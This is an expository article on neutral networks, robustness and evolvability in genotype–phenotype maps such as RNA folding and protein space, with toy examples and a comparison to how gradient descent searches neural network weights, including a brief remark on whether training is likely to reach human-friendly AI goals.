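# Neutral networks, robustness and evolvability: how search finds rare solutions in evolution and in AI training

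## Share and reachability in a search space

A neutral network is a set of genetic sequences that produce the same molecular form or function and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift across the network without losing fitness, and different parts of the network lie one mutation away from different new forms. Biologists use this idea to help explain how evolution finds working molecules even though only a tiny fraction of possible sequences produce them. Some machine learning researchers now ask whether the possible settings of an artificial neural network have a similar geometry, since that would affect which solutions training tends to find.

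Proteins are chains of amino acids. Natural proteins use 20 kinds, so a chain of 100, which is short for a protein, has 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) possible sequences. According to an estimate in Nautilus' *The Strange Inevitability of Evolution*, evolution has had time to make only around 10⁵⁰ different proteins. In 1969 Frank Salisbury concluded from a similar comparison that mutation was extremely unlikely to produce a working protein, which would leave natural selection with nothing to select.

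The two figures do not prove that on their own, because neither gives the fraction of sequences that perform a given function. If evolution drew sequences at random, 10⁵⁰ draws would probably be enough to find any function that more than one sequence in 10⁵⁰ performs. The comparison also treats each mutation as a random draw from the whole space, but a real mutation makes a small change to a sequence that already works.

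### Protein space

In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), the British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith answered Salisbury with a word game. The player turns one word into another of the same length by changing one letter at a time, and every word on the way must mean something, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Words stand for proteins, letters for amino acids and meaning for function. Intermediate proteins usually have to work too. If two changes together would improve a protein but either alone would ruin it, selection will usually remove the half-changed forms before the other mutation occurs, so the improvement almost never happens.

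Maynard Smith imagined all possible sequences arranged in a "protein space", where two sequences are neighbours if a single substitution turns one into the other. Evolution can travel through this space if a working protein has, on average, more than one working neighbour. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, but the genetic code allows only about 1,000 of them to be reached in one step, so roughly one in a thousand of these has to work. The working fraction of the whole space can be far smaller, and Maynard Smith thought it probably was, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a sequence picked at random.

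Maynard Smith (1962), in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, had earlier used the same word ladder and inequality, but there he defined the fraction as the share of all sequences that are working proteins. By 1970 he defined it as the share of a working protein's neighbours that also work, a small change that makes up most of his reply to Salisbury.

The game also has dead ends. ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE lead only to one another, if one ignores a few obscure words. The 1962 essay predicted that some proteins would be isolated in the same way, so that evolution could not reach them however useful they were. It also raised the possibility that people might one day write the DNA for such proteins and breed farm animals that could digest nylon.

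### Genotypes, phenotypes and neutral networks

Later work extended the picture beyond proteins. A genotype is the heritable sequence that the search changes, such as a string of RNA or DNA. A phenotype is the form or function that a genotype produces, and a genotype–phenotype map assigns a phenotype to every genotype. The usual example is RNA, because a computer can predict from the sequence which bases will pair and so what shape the strand will fold into. There are 4ⁿ RNA sequences of length n, but the number of shapes grows only as about 1.8ⁿ (Wagner 2008, *Robustness and evolvability*), so many sequences must fold into the same shape.

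Each RNA sequence of length n has 3n neighbours, because each of its n bases can change into three others. Genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by these single-base changes form a neutral network. If a phenotype's genotypes fall into several unconnected pieces, each piece is called a neutral component. Manrubia and Cuesta (2010) write in *Neutral networks of genotypes* that a sequence can move anywhere within a connected piece without losing fitness.

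A genotype's robustness is the fraction of its single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged, and its evolvability is the number of different phenotypes one mutation away. A more robust genotype tends to be less evolvable, because a mutation that preserves the phenotype cannot also produce a new one. The evolvability of a whole neutral network is the number of different phenotypes one mutation away from any of its genotypes. A large network can border many phenotypes even if most mutations to any one genotype leave the phenotype unchanged.

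A mutation is neutral only with respect to a particular phenotype in a particular setting. In *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, Wagner (2005) gives the example of a mutation that alters how well a bacterium extracts energy from gluconate, a carbon source. The mutation may make no difference where other sugars dominate, but a large difference where gluconate is the only carbon source. A neutral step can also change which later mutations are harmless. This is one reason drift along a neutral network opens up new possibilities.

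A fitness landscape assigns a fitness value to every genotype. Three quantities describe how a search of such a landscape relates to a given outcome, and they are easy to confuse:

- The outcome's *share* is the fraction of the whole space that produces it. Someone who draws genotypes uniformly at random needs about 1/share tries on average to hit it.
- An *accessible path* to the outcome is a series of single mutations in which no step lowers fitness. From a given start, such a path either exists or it doesn't.
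- The outcome's *reachability* is the probability that a given search process, from a given start, arrives there.

The chance that a random draw finds a solution depends only on the solution's share of the space. A local search moves only to neighbours, so what it can reach next depends on what borders the region it currently occupies. Biologists use "navigability" for how easily a population can cross a landscape to high fitness. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that the term has no agreed measure. They propose weighting the height of each fitness peak by the probability that a population ends up on it.

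### Sixteen strings

A space small enough to write out shows how these quantities come apart. Take the 16 strings of four binary digits and let a mutation flip one digit, so that every string has four neighbours. Suppose that 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111 share one viable phenotype, that 1111 has a fitter one, and that the other eleven strings are lethal. The population starts at 0000. Three of its four mutations kill and the remaining one leads to 0001, from which the viable moves are back to 0000 or on to 0011, and so on along a chain:

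0000 – 0001 – 0011 – 0111 – 1111

The target has a share of 1/16. Robustness is 1/4 at the two ends of the neutral network and 1/2 in the middle, and 0111 is the only string in the network with a neighbor that has a new viable phenotype. But given enough time, a lineage that drifts back and forth along the network will reach 1111 without ever losing fitness, so the target's reachability is 1.

If each mutation flips a random digit and lethal mutations leave the string unchanged, the walk takes 40 mutations on average, compared with 16 draws when strings are picked at random. The walk is faster than random drawing only in longer strings. Along the same chain in strings of n digits, it takes n²(n+1)/2 mutations on average. For n = 100, that is about half a million mutations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, random draws.

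Now let 0000 be the only viable string at the start, with four targets: 1111, 1110, 1101 and 1011. The targets' share is 4/16, so random drawing takes four tries on average to hit one. A search by single mutations never reaches one, because every neighbour of 0000 is lethal and the nearest target is three mutations away. If the strings in between were unfit but not lethal, a large population could sometimes get across, since a few weak mutants may survive long enough to mutate again. Maynard Smith thought such double steps were probably too rare to matter in evolution. Srivastava and colleagues review later theory on the population sizes at which they become important.

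An accessible path doesn't guarantee that a search will reach its target either. In the chain example, suppose 1000 is also viable, and is slightly fitter than the network but less fit than 1111. Its only viable neighbour is 0000, which is less fit, so a lineage that steps to 1000 is stuck. The share of 1111 is still 1/16 and the path to it is intact, but a walk from 0000 that accepts every harmless or helpful mutation now ends at 1111 only one time in five. In a real population the chance would be lower, because a beneficial mutation is more likely to spread than a neutral one.

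The same is true of larger models. In one family of landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, a larger genetic alphabet creates more accessible paths to the highest peak, but these make up a smaller fraction of all accessible paths. Paths can also be too long to use. The review describes a landscape built by Artem Kaznatcheev that has a single peak and genotypes of only 120 sites. Selection always leads to the peak, but at one successful mutation per second the climb would take longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether any natural landscapes are like this.

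### Two senses of "rare"

There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, RNA sequences of length 100. A phenotype with a share of 10⁻²⁰ is very rare. At a billion random draws a second, finding it would take about 3,000 years on average. But about 10⁴⁰ sequences produce it, which is more than enough to form a neutral network if they connect. Any two sequences differ in at most 100 places, so the space is only 100 steps across despite its size.

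The phenotype is common compared with the full list of RNA shapes, but somewhat uncommon compared with the shapes that mutations mostly produce. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, estimated how the number of RNA shapes grows with sequence length. Their formula gives about 5 × 10²³ shapes at length 100, so the average shape has a share of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, and a shape with a share of 10⁻²⁰, like this one, is several thousand times more common than average. But a random sequence usually folds into a shape that is even more common, because a few phenotypes take up most of the genotypes and a great many take up very few, a pattern called phenotypic bias. By the same estimates, about three quarters of all sequences fold into some 10¹⁹ shapes, each with a share of very roughly 10⁻¹⁹.

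Absolute share determines whether blind sampling could ever succeed. Relative share affects which phenotype an evolving population meets first, since in RNA the rate at which a new shape appears is roughly proportional to the number of sequences that fold into it. Dingle and colleagues therefore think neutral networks only partly answer Salisbury. If working molecules really were extremely rare, they would be hard to find even if every network were connected. They suggest that for many jobs the right broad outline is enough, and that shapes with such an outline are plentiful among the common ones. On this view, Salisbury defined the target too narrowly, and the share that matters is the combined share of all the shapes that would do the job.

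### Training as search

Training an AI system is also a search. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and every setting of the weights is a point in a parameter space with one dimension per weight. The loss measures how badly the network performs on the training examples with a given setting. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually starts from random weights, takes a small random batch of examples, calculates the direction in which changing the weights would lower the loss on that batch most steeply, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. A successful run ends in a low-loss region, a set of weight settings that perform almost equally well on the training task. Where it ends depends on the search method as well as the loss landscape. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*,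 Yu and Morozov (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, once with SGD and once with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. The curvature method found deeper minima that SGD did not reach, but those solutions did worse on new images. Both methods searched the same landscape, so each minimum occupied the same share of the parameter space for both.

The parallel with evolution is close enough to write down in equations. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) matches genotype to weights and fitness to negative loss, and Michael Desai's contribution to *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) raises the possibility of precise links between evolution's success in high-dimensional spaces and the training of large models. But weights, unlike genotypes, vary continuously, so a share here is a fraction of volume and depends on how volume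 is measured. SGD also moves a single point along the slope of the loss, while a population spreads over many points and mutates without regard to fitness.

The last difference may explain a negative result. In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) trained small networks alternately on two tasks, following a biological model in which the size of a neutral set helps determine how well a population copes with alternating environments. Across 9,720 runs, the size of the corresponding set of weights explained at most 0.03 per cent of the variation in how much the networks forgot and how close they came to mastering both tasks. The degree of conflict between the tasks explained about 50 per cent of the variation in forgetting and 94 per cent of the variation in joint mastery. Skriloff suggests that a population samples much of a neutral set, while one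 SGD run occupies a single point in it. The experiment measured how networks cope with switching between tasks, not which of several solutions training finds first.

That last question matters for AI safety. Only a small share of the goals that a capable AI system could have would be friendly to human beings, and some people infer that training is unlikely to produce one of them. This infers low reachability from a small share. The same inference fails on the four-bit chain, where the target has a share of 1/16 and the walk always arrives. Inferring high reachability from a large share can also fail, as it does where a quarter of the strings are targets and 0000 has no viable neighbour. But share is often informative. RNA shapes with more sequences tend to appear first, and if training has a similar bias, a small share is some evidence of low reachability. The strength of that evidence depends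 on where training starts and on what borders the regions it passes through.

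## Theory of when neutral genotypes connect

On the four-bit chain, a population can reach 1111 without losing fitness only because the neutral strings are next to one another. Most sequence spaces are too big to check string by string, so theorists first assumed that neutral genotypes were scattered at random and asked how many there would have to be for them to connect.

### Full connection

Reidys, Stadler and Schuster (1997), in *Generic properties of combinatory maps*, asked this about RNA. They placed the neutral genotypes only among sequences compatible with a given shape, because most sequences cannot fold into it. A shape is a list of which positions pair with which, and only six combinations of bases can pair: A with U, G with C and G with U, each in either order. A sequence is compatible with a shape if every two positions that pair in the shape hold bases that can pair. For a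 shape with 30 pairs, only about one sequence in 6 × 10¹² is compatible. A compatible sequence may still fold into some other, more stable shape, so the model includes each compatible sequence in the neutral set with probability λ.

Changing one base of a pair often breaks the pair, so the model also counts the replacement of a whole pair as a single step. Forst, Reidys and Weber (1995), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Optimization*, describe the compatible sequences as a combination of two spaces, one with four letters for the unpaired positions and one with six letters for the pairs. In a space with κ letters, the threshold for connection is

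λ* = 1 − κ^(−1/(κ−1)),

which is 0.5 for two letters, about 0.37 for four and about 0.30 for six. If λ is above this value and the sequences are long, the neutral set is almost certain to be connected. It is also almost certain to be dense, which means that every compatible sequence either belongs to it or is one step away from it.

The formula comes from counting the sequences that have no neutral neighbour. A sequence of length n has n(κ−1) neighbours, and the chance that none of them is neutral is (1−λ)^(n(κ−1)). There are κⁿ sequences, so the expected number without a neutral neighbour is [κ(1−λ)^(κ−1)]ⁿ. As n grows, this number shrinks towards zero if the expression in square brackets is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. The expression equals 1 at λ*. With four letters and n = 100, the expected number is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at λ = 0.4 and about 5 × 10¹³ at λ = 0.3. Isolated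 sequences are also the last obstacle to connection. Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, note that in the two-letter case a set with no isolated genotypes is very likely to be connected.

Full connection is a strict condition, because one isolated sequence is enough to violate it. Below the threshold for full connection, Reidys, Stadler and Schuster still find one giant component alongside several smaller ones.

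In this model λ is both the share of compatible sequences that have the phenotype and the average robustness, which is the average fraction of a neutral sequence's neighbours that are also neutral. The two are equal only because the model assigns each sequence to the neutral set independently of its neighbours. Maynard Smith used these two fractions in 1962 and 1970, so his change of definition would have made no difference on a randomly scattered landscape.

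### Giant clusters and holey landscapes

A population needs its own genotype to belong to a large connected set of neutral genotypes, but that set need not include all of them. Gavrilets and Gravner (1997), in *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, worked out when such a set exists. In their model, a genotype has L loci (gene positions), each with two variants. Each genotype is viable with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise lethal. They call this a "holey" landscape because it resembles a flat surface full of holes.

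How viable genotypes connect depends on whether p is above or below roughly 1/L, which is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 loci. Below this threshold, even the largest clusters contain only on the order of L genotypes, and typically a single path joins two members. Above it, a giant cluster contains a fixed fraction of all viable genotypes, comes near every point in the space and has many paths between its members. Reidys (2007) proved in *Large components in random induced subgraphs of n-cubes* that there is only one such giant cluster.

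The threshold 1/L comes from counting the viable genotypes found by exploring outwards from one viable genotype. That genotype has L neighbours, of which pL are viable on average. Each viable neighbour has L − 1 other neighbours, and again about pL of them are viable. If pL is below 1, each step finds fewer new viable genotypes on average than the last, and the exploration soon dies out. If pL is above 1, it can continue indefinitely, and the large trees that grow from different starting points merge. This is Maynard Smith's condition that a working protein needs more than one working neighbour.

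Viable genotypes connect more easily in spaces with many dimensions because each extra locus gives every genotype another neighbour, so a smaller share of genotypes must be viable for each to have one viable neighbour on average. On a square grid, where each cell has four neighbours and paths often meet, about 59 per cent of cells must be open before a giant cluster forms. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, short paths seldom meet, so nearly every step leads to a new genotype.

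The giant cluster grows quickly once p passes the threshold. Gravner and colleagues' equation for the family tree implies that the fraction S of viable genotypes in the giant cluster satisfies S = 1 − e^(−pLS). With 1,000 loci, the giant cluster contains about 18 per cent of viable genotypes when p is 0.11 per cent, 80 per cent when p is 0.2 per cent, and 94 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent.

Gavrilets and Gravner used this to explain how new species could form without any population crossing a fitness valley. Two populations drift apart along the giant cluster and pick up different mutations, until the two sets of mutations are incompatible.

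Extra dimensions help viable types connect even more in continuous spaces. Gravner and colleagues modelled organisms described by n continuous traits, with small cubes of viable trait combinations scattered at random. Two cubes overlap if their centres are less than one side-length apart in every trait, so a cube overlaps any other whose centre lies within a surrounding region 2ⁿ times its own volume. For large n, a giant cluster therefore forms once the viable share exceeds roughly 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a billion for 30 traits. A neural network's parameter space is also continuous, but its low-loss settings are not independently scattered cubes, so this threshold doesn't apply to it.

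But random scattering cannot connect the sequences that produce a very rare phenotype. If the 100-base RNA sequences for a phenotype with a share of 10⁻²⁰ were scattered at random over the whole space, almost none would be next to another, because each has only 300 neighbours. They can form a large network only if they cluster, as Maynard Smith expected working proteins to do. Reidys, Stadler and Schuster build much of this clustering into their model by restricting it to compatible sequences.

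### Where a population settles

A population on a connected network does not spread over it evenly. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, modelled a population in which all genotypes on the network have the same high fitness and all others have a much lower one. In each generation individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, and some of the offspring mutate at one position. A genotype with many neutral neighbours loses fewer offspring to harmful mutations and gains more from its neighbours' mutations. In a very large population the proportions settle when, at every genotype s on the network,

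D × P(s) = the sum of P(t) over all neutral neighbours t of s.

Here P(s) is the fraction of the population at s, and D is the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. The adjacency matrix of the network is a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbouring genotypes and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying the list of proportions by this matrix rescales the list by D, so D is an eigenvalue of the matrix. It must be the largest eigenvalue because the proportions are all positive. D therefore depends only on the shape of the network, not on the mutation rate or the size of the fitness advantage.

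A star is the simplest uneven network. Among four-digit binary strings, let 0000 be the hub and its four neighbours, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, the leaves. These five strings are viable and all others are lethal. The hub has four neutral neighbours and each leaf has one, so the plain average is 8/5 = 1.6. Let h be the fraction of the population at the hub and l the fraction at each leaf. The equation above gives D × h = 4l and D × l = h, so D² = 4 and D = 2. The hub therefore holds twice as many individuals as each leaf, or a third of the population, compared with a fifth under an even spread. Half of all mutants survive, compared with 40 per cent under an even spread.

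*Eigenvalues of neutral networks* (2015) defines a phenotype's robustness as this long-run population average, which is 0.5 for the star. Averaging over genotypes equally would give 0.4.

The result holds only if the population is large enough, given its mutation rate. If fewer than one mutant arises per generation on average, nearly everyone shares one genotype. The population then moves as a single random walker that tries a mutation and stays put if the mutation is harmful. It spends equal time at every genotype on the network, so the average falls back to 1.6.

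Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested both cases with simulated RNA of 18 bases, on a network of 51,028 sequences that fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 neighbours, of which 12.0 are neutral on average across the network. The largest eigenvalue, which predicts the average in an evolving population, is about 15.7. Populations converged to this value whether they started at a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. The population average stayed near 12.0 when population size times mutation rate was below 1, and reached 15.7 only when the product was about 500. Sumedha, Martin and Peliti, in *Population size effects in evolutionary dynamics on neutral networks and toy landscapes*, later found that the gap between the population average and the predicted value shrinks in inverse proportion to this product, so doubling the population at a fixed mutation rate halves the gap.

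*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) infers properties of a protein's neutral network from evolutionary quantities. It estimates the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, divided by the number of possible neighbours, at 0.51. This is higher than the average fraction of neighbours that are neutral, so some sequences in the network must have more neutral neighbours than others. In a loosely similar way, SGD appears to drift towards flat regions of the loss landscape.

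The shift towards robust genotypes slows the discovery of new phenotypes. In the star, a mutation can produce a new phenotype only from a leaf, since every neighbour of the hub is neutral. The leaves hold two thirds of a large population, compared with four fifths if it were spread evenly, so new phenotypes arise a sixth less often.

### Robustness and the speed of adaptation

*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) showed that robustness can speed up adaptation as well as slow it. The paper's model replaces the detailed map from genotype to phenotype with three numbers, q, K and P. Robustness, q, is the probability that a mutation is neutral. Any other mutation produces one of the K phenotypes accessible from the current genotype, which are a random selection from the P phenotypes in the whole landscape. A neutral mutation leads to a new genotype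 with a fresh selection of K. At first all P alternatives are lethal. Then the environment changes and one of them becomes the fittest. The paper studies how long the population takes to produce it.

If K equals P, every genotype can mutate to the target. Neutral mutations don't make it easier to reach, so robustness can only slow adaptation. For example, with 10,000 individuals, a mutation rate of 0.001 and P = 100, ten mutations occur per generation and each hits the target with probability (1−q)/100. The average wait is therefore 10/(1−q) generations, which is 10 with no robustness (q = 0) and 20 at q = 0.5.

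When K is 5, only one genotype in 20 has the target among its accessible phenotypes. Draghi and colleagues call an individual with such a genotype adaptable. At q = 0.01, neutral mutations produce a new adaptable individual only once in 200 generations, and most of these leave no lasting descendants. A population that starts without adaptable members can therefore wait a very long time for the target. At q = 0.5, a new adaptable individual appears every four generations. Each is only about half as likely to produce the target as at q = 0.01, but there are 50 times as many of them. At q = 0.99, they appear about every two generations, but each is 50 times less likely to produce the target than at q = 0.5. The wait is therefore shortest at an intermediate robustness, and the best value of q rises as K/P falls.

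Averaged over all genotypes, the chance that a mutation produces the target is (1−q)/P, whatever K is, so robustness does not make the average mutation more useful. But when K is small, a few genotypes have a good chance of producing the target and most have none, and a population with little robustness is stuck with whichever genotype it has. Neutral mutations spread the population over many genotypes, so some members are likely to have one that can mutate to the target. A larger population or a higher mutation rate also spreads the population out, even when robustness is low. Draghi and colleagues found that adaptation time in those conditions came closer to the simple pattern in which robustness only slows adaptation.

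Draghi and colleagues relaxed several of the model's strong assumptions. The pattern held when a neutral mutation replaced only some of the K phenotypes, when robustness varied across the network, and when the alternatives were harmful but not lethal. Where robustness varied, the population moved towards robust genotypes, as van Nimwegen and colleagues had predicted, and the formula still worked with the population's average q. For RNA of 40 bases, Draghi and colleagues estimated that K is about 19, that P is more than 60,000, and that a neutral mutation replaces about 30 per cent of the accessible phenotypes. Simulated RNA populations also adapted fastest at intermediate robustness.

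The model assumes that every phenotype is equally likely to be among the K. This assumption matters a great deal for rare solutions, and phenotypic bias violates it. The model therefore explains how neutral drift can widen a search, but not which phenotypes the search is more likely to find.

A network that borders many phenotypes is also less likely to be a dead end. Srivastava and colleagues review a theorem for landscapes in which each neutral component receives a random fitness. A component that borders ε others is a peak only if it is the fittest of the ε + 1, which has probability 1/(ε + 1). Larger networks tend to border more phenotypes, so they are less often peaks, but a population can spend a very long time wandering inside one. On Biomorphs, a computer model of two-dimensional body forms, 32 per cent of simulated walks were still going after a million steps, and Srivastava and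 colleagues count these as trapped.

### Maps that are not random

The thresholds for random landscapes can be badly wrong for a real map, because the arrangement of neutral genotypes can matter more than their number. For example, the binary strings with an even number of 1s make up half the space, a share far above 1/L. But flipping one digit always makes the number of 1s odd, so no two of these strings are neighbours.

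RNA mostly departs from the random model in the other direction, with neutral networks that are better connected than the model predicts. The 18-base network that van Nimwegen and colleagues studied belongs to a set of about 3 million compatible sequences, of which about 56,000, or 1.9 per cent, fold into the target shape. Each sequence in the set has at most 30 neighbours within it that differ by a single-base change. If the 56,000 were scattered at random, each would have about half a neutral neighbour on average, too few for a giant cluster. On the real network the average is 12. The random model can also overestimate connectivity in RNA, because the rules of base pairing split some networks that the model predicts would be connected.

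Gravner and colleagues examined what happens when neighbouring genotypes tend to resemble each other. They first joined some neighbours at random into blocks that share a phenotype, then made each block viable or inviable at random. If each genotype is joined to half a neighbour on average, the share needed for a giant cluster falls from 1/L to 0.5/L, because viable blocks are bigger and have more neighbours. But if each is joined to two neighbours on average, the required share rises to about 2.9/L. A single block then covers about 80 per cent of the space and is almost certainly inviable, which makes most of each genotype's neighbours inviable too. The formula behind these figures comes from a heuristic argument, though simulations with 10 to 20 loci gave curves of the same general shape.

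In another of their models, certain pairs of gene variants at different loci are incompatible, and any genotype containing such a pair is inviable. With 1,000 loci and about 500 random incompatibilities, at most about 10⁻³¹ of all genotypes are viable, yet the formula for large numbers of loci gives a 91 per cent chance that all the viable ones lie in one cluster. The same number of genotypes scattered at random would be too sparse to connect, but here any viable genotype has many loci that can change freely, so it sits inside a large block of other viable genotypes.

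In the same model, a landscape almost certainly has no viable genotypes once there are more incompatibilities than loci. The average number of viable genotypes per landscape nevertheless stays extremely large until there are nearly 2.8 incompatibilities per locus, because a tiny minority of landscapes contain enormous numbers of them. A calculation based on each genotype's neighbours, like the one that gives the 1/L threshold, would predict a giant cluster even in landscapes that have no viable genotypes.

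For real molecules, it is hard even to establish that a neutral network exists. *Neutral Networks of Sequence to Shape Maps* (2007) describes a proof as practically impossible, so the only evidence comes from local measurements, such as the number of neutral neighbours. Its own proof covers an artificial family of maps designed to make a proof possible. For short RNA sequences, a computer can fold every sequence and check directly which ones are connected.

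## Genotype–phenotype maps enumerated by computer

A strand of RNA folds when some of its bases pair, and most sequences could pair in many ways. Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, count about 45 possible structures on average for a sequence of 12 bases. Folding programs estimate each structure's energy from laboratory measurements of small motifs and pick the structure with the lowest energy. Researchers treat this structure as the phenotype because the molecule spends more time in it than in any other. This phenotype records only which positions pair, so it leaves out the strand's three-dimensional form and what the strand does.

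Every extra base multiplies the number of sequences by four, so complete enumeration soon becomes impossible. García-Martín, Catalán and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical theory of phenotype abundance distributions*, folded all 4.3 billion sequences of 16 bases. Gruner, Giegerich and colleagues, in *Analysis of RNA Sequence Structure Maps by Exhaustive Enumeration*, had earlier reached 30 bases by folding only sequences made of G and C or of A and U. For longer strands, researchers fold random samples or use inverse folding, an algorithm that starts from a shape and looks for sequences that fold into it.

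### Shape-space covering

In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1993) used inverse folding and found that the sequences for any one shape are scattered over the whole space, and that neutral networks extend right across it. They also found that every common shape can be reached from any sequence with far fewer mutations than the strand has bases, which biologists call shape-space covering. They concluded that evolution needs to search only a small fraction of sequences to find a suitable target and is very unlikely to miss it.

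A rough count shows why common shapes are close. About 2.6 × 10¹⁹ other sequences lie within 11 mutations of any sequence of 100 bases. The common shapes, which most random sequences of this length fold into, each account for very roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of all sequences. If the sequences for each shape are scattered evenly, each common shape should appear at least once within 11 mutations. A shape with a share of 10⁻⁴⁰ would be about 31 mutations away, so the conclusion of Schuster and colleagues holds only for common shapes.

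A nearby sequence may still be out of reach if the sequences in between don't work. Neutral networks help because a population can drift along them until it is one mutation away. According to *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018), most of the common phenotypes border one another somewhere, so a population on any large network can in principle reach nearly all of them.

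### Robustness and evolvability at two levels

Robustness lets a population drift along a network, but it also reduces the number of mutations that produce a new shape, so it was unclear whether robustness helps or hinders evolution in finding new forms. Wagner resolved this in 2008 by measuring robustness and evolvability separately for genotypes and for phenotypes. A phenotype's robustness is the average robustness of all the sequences that fold into its shape, and its evolvability is the number of other shapes that one mutation in any of those sequences can produce.

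Wagner used RNA of 30 bases, which has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences, so Wagner had to work from samples. In a million random sequences, the most common shape appeared about 1,600 times, while some shapes appeared only once. For the genotype test, Wagner designed one sequence for each of 75,000 shapes by inverse folding, then folded all 90 neighbours of each sequence. The rank correlation between genotype robustness and evolvability was −0.64.

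For the phenotype test, Wagner took the 25,000 most common shapes, designed 100 sequences for each, and found a correlation of +0.55. One reason is that common shapes are more robust and also have far more sequences. Across the sampled shapes, frequency varied 1,600-fold while the robustness of individual sequences varied only 37-fold, so the gain in network size far outweighs the loss around each sequence. The other reason is that different parts of a network border different shapes. Wagner pooled the shapes found around a network's 100 sequences, counted each once, and divided the total by the sum of the 100 separate counts. The median ratio was 0.6, compared with the 0.01 expected if every sequence had the same shapes around it.

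The figure of +0.55 probably overstates the relationship. Wagner could not count all the shapes around a network, so he estimated phenotype evolvability by multiplying the count from 100 sequences by the shape's frequency. Since frequent shapes are also robust, this multiplication produces some of the positive correlation. It also assumes that evolvability grows in proportion to network size, which cannot continue indefinitely because the number of shapes is finite.

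A simulation in the same paper avoids the problem. Wagner started populations of 500 identical sequences on two networks, one for a shape with a frequency of about 10⁻³ and one for a shape a thousand times rarer. After ten generations, populations with the common shape bordered an average of 2,118 different shapes, compared with 874 for those with the rare shape. The common-shape populations had become more diverse because mutations had killed fewer of their members. Across 4,000 shapes, the relationship was weaker, with a correlation of 0.27 between a shape's frequency and the number of shapes its population bordered.

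A sequence that borders many shapes also does not necessarily find a particular one sooner. When Wagner ran random walks from one shape to a distant target, the robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference to how long they took. The median walk passed through 63 shapes before reaching the target, and by then the starting point hardly mattered. Frequent targets took somewhat less time to find.

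### What the maps have in common

Researchers have enumerated or sampled many other maps. In the HP model of proteins, the genotype is a chain of two kinds of unit, one that avoids water and one that doesn't, and the phenotype is the chain's most stable fold on a grid. In the polyomino model, the genotype specifies a set of square tiles with sticky edges, and the phenotype is the structure they assemble into. There are also maps for gene circuits and for metabolism. Aguirre and colleagues and the 2026 review by Srivastava and colleagues list properties that most of them share:

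- A few phenotypes have most of the genotypes, which is phenotypic bias.
- A phenotype's robustness grows with the logarithm of its share.
- More robust phenotypes are also more evolvable, as Wagner found for RNA.
- The networks of common phenotypes extend across the space and border one another.
- Simple phenotypes tend to have far more genotypes than complex ones.

The logarithm has a simple explanation. Suppose that a phenotype requires a particular base at c of a sequence's L positions and that the other positions are free. Its share is 4^(−c), and its robustness is the fraction of positions that are free, 1 − c/L. Writing f for the share gives

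robustness = 1 + log₄(f)/L.

With 30 bases, a phenotype that fixes ten positions has a share of about one in a million and a robustness of 2/3. A phenotype that fixes five has a share about a thousand times larger, but its robustness is only slightly higher, at 5/6. On a random map, robustness equals share, so both phenotypes would have almost no robustness.

Most real positions are somewhere between fixed and free. García-Martín and colleagues give each position an effective number of letters it can hold without changing the phenotype, and multiply these numbers to estimate how many genotypes the phenotype has. For long RNA strands, they put the number at about 1.2 for paired positions and 2.8 for unpaired ones. The product predicts the sizes of the components in 16-base RNA well, and it also helps explain phenotypic bias. The logarithm of the product is a sum of many varying terms, which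 tends to follow a bell curve, so the sizes themselves spread over many orders of magnitude.

### Fragmented networks

The rules of base pairing limit how far a population can drift without changing shape. Single mutations can turn the pair G–C into G–U and then A–U, or C–G into U–G and then U–A, but they cannot turn G–C into C–G without breaking the pair. Each pair joins a purine (A or G) to a smaller base (C or U). To swap the two sides, both bases have to change, and after the first change there are either two purines or none. Neither combination can pair.

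Schaper, Johnston and Louis (2011) explain in *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* why the neutral network of an RNA shape is usually fragmented. Each base pair in a shape has an orientation that neutral mutations cannot reverse. A shape with n pairs has 2ⁿ combinations of orientations, so its sequences usually fall into at least 2ⁿ separate components. This argument applies to strands of any length, and longer strands tend to have more pairs.

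Schaper and colleagues checked this by folding every sequence of 15 bases. The neutral networks of the 431 shapes had 12,526 components in total, or about 29 per shape. One shape had 216, and only a few rare shapes had a single component. Among the most common shapes, the 2ⁿ largest components were usually similar in size and much larger than the rest, as expected if orientation is the main cause of the fragmentation. When both bases of a pair could change in one step, a single giant component dominated most of the large networks. The random model of Reidys, Stadler and Schuster allows this step, which is why it predicts connected networks where single mutations leave them fragmented. Such double changes are very rare in nature.

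A population's robustness and evolvability therefore depend on the component where it started, and they vary a great deal among components with the same shape. Larger components were more robust, and more robust components were more evolvable, with a correlation of 0.81. This supports Wagner's result using a complete count instead of an estimate, but for components rather than phenotypes.

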